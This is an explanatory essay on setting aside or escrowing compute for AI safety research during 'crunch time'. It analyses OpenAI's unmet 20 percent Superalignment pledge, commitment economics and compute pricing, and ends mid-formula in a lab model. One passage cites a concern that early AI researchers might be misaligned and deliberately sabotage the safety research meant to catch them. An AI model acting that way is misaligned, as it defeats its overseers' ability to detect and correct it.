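# Escrowed and pre-reserved compute as a commitment to future AI safety research

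## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the problem of promising future compute

Compute is the capacity used to train, study and run AI models, and a compute reserve is compute, or an enforceable claim on it, set aside in advance for later AI safety research. Most compute comes from specialised chips (GPUs), and customers usually rent it by the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. The case for a reserve is that a promise of future compute may not be kept. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, can promise now to give compute to safety research at a later and more dangerous stage, when they will also have most reason to break that promise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, and within a year the team that expected to receive the compute no longer existed. No AI company appears to have gone beyond a promise and put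 compute for safety research in escrow, where a third party holds an asset and hands it over only when stated conditions are met.

### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier lab uses its compute to serve customers, to do capability research and to do safety research. Serving customers involves inference, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful, mostly by training new models and trying out better methods. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing.

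Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of a lab that divides one stock of chips among capability research, customers and safety. An extra percentage point for safety therefore has to come from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, the lab advances more slowly, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up but also delays whatever the better models would have provided. Gan starts the model at 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. This split is a scenario rather than a measurement, although Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went on something other than paying customers.

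A lab seems able to move compute from one use to another very easily. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", from which it supplies its researchers, the teams that build its models, its paying customers and its own internal needs. Anthropic also states there that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had. So a lab has no idle compute to give safety researchers. Somebody else wants every hour they get, and the lab can take that hour back just by changing the schedule.

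### Crunch time

The amounts at stake would be modest if human researchers kept running the safety experiments, but many people in the field expect that to change. They use the phrase "crunch time" for a short period when AI does much of AI research and decisions about safety matter most. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that once AI has automated most research and development at a leading lab, progress that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might take a year or two, or even six months. In her default picture, society has about twelve months between that point and systems that nobody can control.

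She proposes using those months to redirect as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protective work. Alignment comes first, then defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and better tools for collective decisions. She finds some version of this in the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of making later AI systems safe.

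That labour requires chips both for experiments and for the AI researchers' own thinking, whereas human alignment researchers need salaries, and chips only for experiments. A lab that wants a thousand times as many AI researchers needs a thousand times the inference compute. More than 80 percent of the grant money from Cotra's foundation went to salaries at the time, and she thought that in a few years most of it should perhaps go to renting GPU time or buying access to models. A lab faces the same shift on a far larger scale.

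Cotra named several ways the plan could fail that no amount of compute would fix. AI might go from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, leaving no time to redirect anything. The first systems to speed up AI research might be good at nothing else. They might also be misaligned and deliberately do bad work on the research meant to catch them. But she guessed that the labs' plans would most likely fail because the labs would not redirect much of their AI labour to safety. Their plans contain no figures for how much would go to safety at that stage, and the labs would be under heavy pressure from competitors. A lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put 100 of them on safety. This is one informed person's guess, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, had expected her to say that alignment would turn out to be too hard. Still, of the failures she named, this is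 the one that a compute reserve could help prevent.

### What OpenAI promised, and what the team received

OpenAI had such a plan early and quantified it. On 5 July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the goal as building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scaling up its work with "vast amounts of compute". The intermediate steps would also need a lot of compute. OpenAI meant to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside models, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

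OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike thought this was a serious commitment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. The fullest account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), appeared on 21 May. It drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and they agreed that OpenAI had never given the team close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

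OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. The pledge did not change this process. Superalignment got an ordinary allocation, far below the promised level, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for flex compute. One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but this source said that the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

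Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares. But Leike and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, have backed the central point under their own names. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that September that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

The sources disagree on timing. Five of them said that the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was soon reinstated. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. Another source said that the shortage had been there from the start. On the first account, the pledge held, to the extent that it held at all, because one powerful person stood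 behind it, whereas on the second, OpenAI never turned it into a budget.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but it did answer five US senators who wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied within about two weeks that it had committed to allocate at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team, and that it was keeping to it. This part of the reply gave no figure for how much compute OpenAI was actually giving to safety.

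Part of this is a fair reading of the 2023 announcement. OpenAI had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. It did not say that the whole 20 percent would go to Superalignment, though the opening paragraph makes that easy to assume by announcing the team and the compute together. The other part fits less well, because "AI safety" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. OpenAI distinguished the two in the announcement, describing the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with compute it would have spent anyway.

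OpenAI's leaders also said they had come to see the research differently. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that safety work should put much more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. People can hold that view in good faith, but it would also have suited anyone who wanted the chips back, and outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason for it.

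Another point in OpenAI's favour is that, on the pledge's literal wording, it has not run out of time. The four years that began in July 2023 end in July 2027, and OpenAI could deliver most of the compute at the very end.

### How much was 20 percent?

By the pledge's fourth year, the promised compute would be tiny compared with the rest of OpenAI's compute. The pledge covered only compute "secured to date" in July 2023, and a frontier lab's compute grows very fast. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year at the time of the pledge and that the yearly total triples each year. Twenty percent of the first year's compute is 20 units. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5 units a year, out of yearly totals of 100, 300, 900 and 2,700.

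The team never learned whether OpenAI meant this or something else. Kahn's source listed several possibilities that were still open: 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The table below applies the figures above to each possibility and adds the public's looser reading in the first row.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
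|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The top row is forty times the bottom one, yet both are possible readings of "20 percent". The senators' question used wording close to the top row. OpenAI's reply, which referred to "resources we had secured", fits any of the lower three. Faster growth widens the gap. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year, and the 5 units shrink to less than 0.1 percent of the total in year four.

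Kahn's sources describe a team that got far too little compute in its first year, when 5 units would have been a noticeable share and the research agenda needed them. OpenAI as a company may well have used 20 units on some kind of safety work by now, since 20 units have become so little. That would satisfy the letter of the promise but give almost nothing to the automated research it was meant to support. A pledge of a fixed amount becomes less significant the longer the lab delays, because the lab's total compute keeps growing. Pledging a share avoids this problem, since 5 percent of a stock that doubles in six months is twice as much compute after six months, but it requires the lab to give up more and more.

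### Why the promise gives way

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best to its maker at first but the maker later prefers to drop it. "Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) sets out the problem, using a flood plain as one example. A government does not want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believe this, they stay away, and nobody needs a dam. But once a town stands on the plain, the government's best choice is to build the dam, and people who foresee this build their houses regardless. The government need not have lied or changed what it cares about. The announcement could help only by discouraging people from building, so once they have built, keeping to it does only harm.

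A pledge of compute works the same way. The company gets much of the benefit early, as safety researchers join, regulators and the public are reassured, and employees with doubts stay on. OpenAI's announcement was also a recruitment notice, with links for engineers and scientists to apply. The company has to supply the chips later, after the researchers have already joined.

The OpenAI case is an imperfect example of changing incentives breaking a pledge. If the shortage was there from the start, as one of Kahn's sources said, poor planning or half-hearted intentions explain it about as well as a change in incentives does. It also happened in 2023 and 2024, well before AI was doing much AI research. Because the pledge failed under the ordinary competition for chips of those years, it gives little reason to think a similar one would survive crunch time.

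One can put the choice as a simple condition. A lab that cares only about its own interests will break the promise when the gain from diverting the compute is larger than the cost of breaking the promise:

A × (u − s) > B

Here A is the number of GPU-hours promised, u is the value to the lab of one GPU-hour in its best other use, and s is the value to the lab of that hour in safety research. B is the total cost to the lab of breaking the promise, such as lost staff, bad press, contract damages or trouble with regulators. Suppose a lab promises 10 million GPU-hours, u is $2 an hour higher than s, and B is $50 million. Diverting the compute would gain the lab $20 million and cost it $50 million, so it keeps its promise. If the difference between u and s rises to $7 an hour, the gain rises to $70 million and the lab breaks its promise, even though neither its character nor the wording of the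 pledge has changed.

There are good reasons to expect such a rise at crunch time. Gan's model allows a rough calculation. In it, capability research advances at the pace

φ × (xK)^ε

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ is the productivity of the AI model that helps with the research. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute; at one half, four times the compute doubles the pace. Over the 18 months of Gan's scenario φ rises tenfold, because stronger models do research faster, and K rises eightfold. One extra GPU-hour then adds about 3.5 times as much progress at the end as at the start. (The figure is ten divided by the square root of eight, since each hour counts for less when the lab has so many.) That alone would take the $2 in the example to $7, if progress kept the same value in dollars. For a pledge of a fixed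 share the temptation grows much faster, since the compute behind the share has also grown eightfold, and diverting it adds about 28 times as much to the pace as it would have done at the start. The kind of pledge that stays meaningful is therefore also the kind that a lab has most reason to break.

A fixed sum of dollars would probably not buy as much progress later, either. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if a leading company slowed down alone, a rival could catch up, so even a lab that wanted to redirect its AI labour would be acting against its narrow interest. She expected the same pressure to affect prices, so an outside group that tried to buy compute at that point might find it far too expensive, because the lab could instead use it to train still more powerful systems.

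Meanwhile B, the penalty for breaking the promise, may shrink. A good reputation is valuable because it helps in later dealings, so a lab's leaders have less reason to worry about what recruits and senators will think afterwards if they believe the next twelve months will settle who leads for good. Outsiders may also know less if the lab keeps its best models to itself. OpenAI's penalty in 2024 was losing some researchers, getting a few weeks of bad press and having to answer a letter from senators. Nobody had a contract under which to sue.

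The remaining term, s, has the opposite effect, and OpenAI also supplied the best example of it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its own development after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it gave safety and alignment work priority as it moved its research into more secure computing environments. Monitoring alone used compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference being monitored, but this figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and does not measure safety research. OpenAI wrote that the new security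 work had caused great cost and delay to its frontier research.

This is evidence that a lab can put safety first even when it has a powerful model and rivals are close behind. When a lab can see a danger, safety work becomes more valuable to the lab itself. But OpenAI acted after an incident, on its own judgement, and could have reversed the decision the next morning. Most of the work it describes (containment, monitoring and better rewards) was also necessary for it to keep training at all. Superalignment was founded to do slower research on how to align systems two generations ahead, which benefits a lab much less in the same quarter.

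### Raising the cost or removing the choice

Some would object that a lab should stay free to change its mind. It may learn that a line of safety research leads nowhere, or that the danger lies elsewhere, and a promise made three years earlier could then tie up chips for no purpose. Gan tests a version of this worry in which a regulator must choose a fixed rule for dividing compute before it knows how productive safety research will be. Among the constant shares Gan tried, committing early did little harm, except where safety work also speeds up capability research. This is weak evidence because it comes from one simulated lab with no live competitor, but it suggests that a lab may lose little by binding itself, provided the promise fixes the amount of compute and leaves the research agenda open.

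Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, collected in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), examines how people can bind themselves. He imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has reason to believe him. The bet makes it more expensive for him to go back on his word, whereas an army that burns the bridge behind it removes the option of retreat altogether.

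A reserve can work in the same two ways. It can raise B, for instance through a contract under which the lab owes a heavy payment if it withholds the compute. The payment has to exceed what the lab would gain by withholding the compute at crunch time, not just on the day of signing. In the example above, $50 million was plenty at first but too little later, and for a fixed share of compute the payment would have to grow with the lab. Or the reserve can take the decision away from the lab by passing the compute, or the legal claim to it, to a custodian, the person or body that holds the reserve and applies the rules for releasing it. Escrow is the clearest form of this. If a custodian had held Superalignment's 20 percent, the team would not have needed Sutskever at every quarterly budget meeting, but it would have needed a custodian that OpenAI could not pressure and a definition of the 20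 percent that the custodian could apply.

Another option is to change u by binding the rivals as well. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that the labs could sign a contract to spend, say, half of their compute on safety, so that none would fall behind the others by doing so. She expected serious trouble with antitrust law. A legal requirement would avoid that, but she doubted that regulators had the technical knowledge to check what each team was working on, or that a statute could easily define safety research. A single lab's reserve doesn't bind its competitors, so it has to be strong enough to hold while they keep racing.

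Schelling's buyer could stake money, which keeps its value until someone settles the bet. A lab can't set compute aside in the same way, because a GPU-hour that nobody uses is lost.

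## Why compute cannot be stored, and what can be held in its place

A GPU-hour exists only while a chip is running, so it cannot be saved for later. A reserve has to hold something that lasts, such as money or chips, which the custodian can turn into GPU-hours when safety researchers need them. Every asset it could hold either loses value before it is converted or depends on someone else to keep a promise.

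### From chips to hours

The yield of a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one machine, follows from a short formula:

GPU-hours per year = chips × 8,760 × utilisation

A cluster of 5,000 chips at 90 percent utilisation does useful work for 90 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year, which yields 39.4 million GPU-hours. If its owner leaves it idle for three years and then runs it for one, it still yields only 39.4 million, and the 118 million GPU-hours it could have produced while idle are lost.

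The formula also limits how fast a reserve can deliver compute. If crunch time lasts six months, delivering 39.4 million chip-hours in that period takes 9,000 chips running continuously. So a promise to provide a total number of chip-hours is incomplete unless it also specifies a rate.

In discussions of storability, compute is usually compared to electricity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, is considering how exchanges should list contracts on the price of compute. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks whether compute is storable and cites as a precedent the agency's earlier description of electricity, which "must be used or consumed on an as-needed basis". *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) assumes that compute cannot be stored and treats reserved compute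 as "a defaultable claim on a non-storable good".

Chips are easier to hold on to than the compute they provide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. The stock of chips is also very large. In *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, which the CFTC quotes, Federico Bandi estimates that the chips installed by the end of 2025 yield services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

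The comparison with electricity fails in one respect, because an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one, whereas a kilowatt-hour is equally good whether the power station is old or new.

### How chips age

Chips wear out, but they usually lose more value to newer chips than to wear. Nvidia's H100 came out in September 2022, and a working one is as fast now as it was then. By September 2026 it rented for $3.28 an hour, against $4.56 for its successor, the H200, and $6.75 for the newer B200, according to prices from the compute trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). If rents reflect usefulness, an H100-hour is worth about half a B200-hour, and a cluster of H100s that yields 39.4 million hours a year provides the equivalent of only about 19 million B200-hours.

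In dollars, though, the H100's rent had just risen by 22 percent in a month. The price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the prevailing view before late 2025 was that H100 rents would drop considerably as Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, came into use.

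The industry also disagrees about how long chips stay useful. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes Stephen Balaban of the cloud company Lambda, who says that Lambda still has working chips that it has fully written off in its accounts, while most owners write theirs off over about six years. The newsletter is more cautious than Balaban, whose business is renting out chips. It argues that old chips held their rental prices because coding agents and other new uses appeared, and that even the sellers don't know whether more will follow. It also cites measurements in which identical chips lost value at rates that differed by 30 to 45 percent depending on the customer.

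By late November 2026 the market seemed to be turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that in the same weeks SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic returned some chips. A custodian can count on a chip falling behind newer ones, but has little basis for predicting its rent in dollars.

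### What a custodian could hold

| Holding | What is left at crunch time | Cost of carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money, which buys whatever hours sellers then offer, at that day's price | Low, and interest brings some of it back |
| Running chips | Working chips, some years behind the newest | Power, cooling, repairs and staff, which rent or useful research can offset |
| Stored chips | Unworn chips, just as outdated, that still need a powered site | Storage, plus all the rent or research they could have provided |
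| Prepaid claim on future hours | The agreed hours, if the seller delivers them | The interest on the money, and the risk that the seller fails |
| Option on capacity | The right to buy hours at an agreed price | A fee, which the holder loses if it never uses the option |
| Shares in chip or AI companies | Money, probably more of it if demand for compute has soared | Little in fees, but prices can fall sharply |
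| Lending swap with a lab | Hours that the lab owes | The safety research that today's hours would have supported |

Cash is the simplest holding, but compute may be unavailable as well as expensive when the custodian needs it. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that providers had rented out all their on-demand capacity, for every type of chip. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A custodian with money but no contract might have had to wait months, which would use up much of a short crunch time.

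Chips that keep running are the closest thing to a store of compute. Safety researchers can use them in the meantime, or the custodian can rent them out and take them back when crunch time comes. Renting them out this way requires short leases. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that some large leases, SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, can already be ended on ninety days' notice after an initial period. But owning a cluster is expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million per megawatt. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so $100 million would pay for two megawatts, or roughly 960 chips, not including electricity. At full use, these would provide 8.4 million chip-hours a year, on much better chips than the H100.

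Storing chips in boxes is close to the worst choice. They don't wear out, but they still become obsolete. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 forgoes about $24,000 in rent for each year it spends in a warehouse. Stored chips also have no site to run in, and MBI Deep Dives notes that power, land and grid connections take years to arrange.

Holding shares avoids the trouble of running machines, and shares should rise if AI makes compute more valuable. But they don't follow rents closely. SemiAnalysis observed that while H100 rents were climbing in early 2026, the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which all rent out GPUs, were near the bottom of their range for the past six to twelve months. Shares in a frontier lab would also give the custodian a financial interest in that lab's commercial success. And the custodian must sell the shares before it can buy hours, so shares have the same problem as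 cash.

The lending swap is the only holding in the table that starts from hours a safety team already has. Suppose the team is entitled to a million GPU-hours this year but would rather have them later. It lends them to the lab, which records a debt in hours and uses them at once for training or for customers, so none are wasted. The lab gives up nothing until the debt falls due. No lab appears to have signed such a contract.

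The problem is the rate of exchange. In Gan's scenario the lab's total compute quadruples in a year, so the lab would have to return four million hours a year later for safety to get back the same share of the total. If rental prices stayed flat, that would be 300 percent interest, and the lab could borrow money far more cheaply and rent the chips elsewhere. It would probably agree to return only somewhat more than it took, and safety's share would shrink. The lab would also owe the hours when it most wants to keep them, as with OpenAI's pledge. The swap at least turns a vague promise into a debt of a definite size, for which the safety team could demand security. But the hours the team lent may have gone into capability research and brought crunch time closer.

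### What $100 million buys

At a round figure of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. In October 2026, the hourly price was $2.74 for completed H100 rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The price of completed rentals is the better guide to what buyers paid, and at that rate $100 million buys 36.5 million hours.

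Suppose one funder keeps the $100 million in cash and another pays it all to a seller in advance for 36.5 million GPU-hours at crunch time. A third buys options. Each option gives the right to buy one GPU-hour for $2.74 and, for illustration, costs 20 percent of that price. The third funder can cover 30.4 million hours, spending $16.7 million on the options and keeping $83.3 million to pay for the hours. The table shows how many million GPU-hours each funder ends up with, ignoring interest and assuming hours are for sale.

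| Price at crunch time | Cash | Prepaid claim | Options plus cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, to $1.37 | 73.0 | 36.5 | 60.8 |
| Stays at $2.74 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| Doubles, to $5.48 | 18.2 | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| Doubles, and the seller fails | 18.2 | 0 | 15.2 |

If the price of compute is equally likely to halve or to double, cash buys more hours on average than the claim does, 45.6 million against 36.5 million. But cash buys most of those hours when compute is cheap, which is when safety researchers would have the least trouble getting it. Cotra expected compute to become very expensive at crunch time. If she is right, the third row matters most, where the price doubles and the claim yields twice as many hours as cash. Three years of interest at 4 percent would only raise the cash figure in that row from 18.2 million hours to 20.5 million.

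If the seller has a 20 percent chance of failing and gives no refund, the claim yields 29.2 million hours on average, although the funder will get either all 36.5 million or none. If the price has doubled, the claim still beats cash on average as long as the seller is more likely to deliver than to fail. If the price hasn't changed, any risk of failure makes the claim worse than cash. A funder holding the options loses less if the seller fails, because they have paid only a sixth of the money.

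A fixed 20 percent is too simple because the risk depends on the price. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* distinguishes sellers that may fail in structurally different ways, and the example suggests two. If the price doubles, the seller can sell the promised hours elsewhere for $200 million, refund the original $100 million and keep the other $100 million, so a plain refund clause would not stop it from backing out. If the price halves, a seller with heavy debts may go bankrupt. Replacing the hours would then cost only $50 million, but the funder has already spent its money. Dividing the claim among several sellers makes the funder less likely to lose everything at once, though it helps less when a general rise in prices tempts all of them to back out.

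### Are future GPU-hours too cheap?

The case for buying claims early would be even stronger if future GPU-hours were underpriced today. This argument came up in an online discussion of *Just Compute*, a proposal for a nonprofit that would buy advanced chips and give academics and other nonprofits access to them. When one participant asked why researchers should prefer compute to dollars, another replied that AI systems may soon automate valuable scientific research, which would make GPU-hours much more valuable. The same participant added that ordinary compute credits are essentially money and would not gain value.

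The mechanism is plausible because today's rents depend on what customers can earn from chips with today's models. If a single GPU could run an AI that did work a lab would pay a person $100 an hour to do, the lab would bid far more than $2.74 an hour for that GPU. New supply would eventually bring the price down, but data centres take years to plan and build, and crunch time might be over by then. A mild version of this has already happened. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in rents in early 2026 to AI agents, and anyone who signed a one-year H100 contract in October 2025, when most observers expected prices to fall, got a bargain.

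Each new generation of chips does more work per dollar, however, so a buyer who waits can expect more compute for the same money. John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, has called the compute market "backwardated", meaning that hours for later delivery cost less than hours now. MBI Deep Dives attributes the gap to current scarcity and the expectation that supply will catch up and chips will keep improving. Contract prices fit this description. Cape Fear Advisors found that buyers paid about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, but $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year ones.

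The five-year discount is less of a bargain than it may look for anyone who wants compute in 2030. Part of it pays the buyer for taking on the risk that rents will fall and for giving the seller a contract to borrow against. The buyer also receives most of the hours well before 2030 and has to find a use for them. Some buyers get no discount for committing early. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 some companies were so anxious to secure future capacity that they paid more than the current rate.

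Investors can follow the same reasoning about AI researchers as a custodian can. AI labs sign most of the largest four- and five-year contracts, and they know more than anyone else about what their next models will do. In Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, calls compute futures "a new asset class". If people with this much money and information were confident that rents would soon rise tenfold, they would already be bidding up the price of long contracts.

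They could still be wrong, but that is hard to show. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to calculate the "right" price. Anyone who calls the GPU-hours of 2029 too cheap is guessing when AI researchers will arrive, how many chips there will be by then and how much return investors will demand for the risk. There are also hardly any public prices to compare with those guesses, since most large deals are private. The contracts on GPU rents that the prediction market Kalshi launched in July 2026 reach only a year ahead (Smalera, 2026, *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*). The exchange operator CME planned to start trading similar futures in October, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that it would not have approval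 in time.

A reserve can be worth buying even if future hours aren't underpriced. People who insure their houses expect to lose money on the policy, but they buy it because it pays out when they need it most. A fairly priced claim on compute does the same for safety research. A custodian who buys one for this reason should not also expect a profit. A funder who expects crunch time sooner than the market does has an additional reason to buy, but may lose money if the market is right.

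### Choosing the unit of the promise

Any claim on future compute also has to specify a unit. GPU-hours are the natural choice, but H100-hours promised for 2029 would be time on a seven-year-old design. One remedy is a standard unit with conversion rates, such as the Standardized Compute Unit described in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). It equals one H100 running for an hour at 16-bit precision (a common number format in AI), with fixed coefficients for other chips. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* that Kalshi prefers separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 because customers use them for different kinds of work. If a reserve used a conversion rate of two to one, a lab could deliver two H100-hours for each B200-hour it owed, and an experiment that needs the newer chip's memory or speed might not run at all.

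A count of arithmetic operations depends less on the type of chip. In China, DataCanvas, which runs AI computing centres, bills by a unit of 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. A supplier with slower chips has to run them for longer, so researchers still get the same number of operations as the hardware ages. However, the slower chips may be on a network too weak for a large training run. Chips also rarely reach their rated speed in real work, so the contract has to count operations delivered rather than rated capacity. Even then, a fixed number of operations becomes a smaller share of the lab's total as that total grows, as happened with OpenAI's pledge.

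Tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, suit a crunch time in which AI systems do the research, because a promise of tokens is then close to a promise of labour. If the promise names a particular model, it becomes outdated quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that a model version keeps the same abilities after its release, so when its revenue falls, the cause is better competitors rather than wear. A promise of tokens "on the best model" avoids this problem but lets the lab decide which model is best, and the lab may keep its strongest one to itself. A market price would not settle which model is best either. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, for example, is a daily average across frontier and freely downloadable models.

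Promising tokens instead of GPU-hours also changes who benefits from more efficient algorithms. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes the gap between token prices and GPU-hour prices as a premium for efficient algorithms. If a new technique doubles the number of tokens produced per GPU-hour, a lab that owes tokens can deliver them with half the chips. If the lab owes GPU-hours, the researchers get twice the output, provided the lab shares the technique. Tokens alone are also of little use to researchers who need to train models or study their internal workings.

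A share of total compute grows with the lab, but the lab can reduce it by defining the total more narrowly, for example by leaving out chips that a partner company runs on its behalf. A promise could combine two units to offset the weaknesses of each, guaranteeing 5 percent of the lab's compute each quarter but never less than a stated number of operations, on chips as new as those the lab uses for its own capability research. The minimum would give researchers a definite amount to claim if the lab shrank or disputed the total.

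## How much to reserve, and when to spend it

Someone has to decide how large a reserve should be and when safety researchers should spend it. Labs seem to give safety little compute today. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. Proposed minimums are much higher. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 25 percent of compute as an example of a legal minimum for published safety research. Both are round numbers, and Gan's model is an attempt to estimate what a given share would achieve.

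### A model of one lab

The model covers the period from when an AI can do all of a lab's software engineering to when one beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This period is roughly what the field calls crunch time, and at full speed it lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The lab starts with the compute split given earlier: 50 percent for capability research (x), 5 percent for safety (s) and 45 percent for customers.

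Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the pace φ × (xK)^ε, where K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it spends on capability. The earlier estimate of what a GPU-hour is worth to the lab used the same formula. Halving x slows the pace by about 30 percent, but the lab reaches F = 1 only 4.1 months late because K keeps growing.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

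σ × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns by watching the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan sets the constant σ, which measures how productive safety research is, so that a month of work at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

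The danger in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

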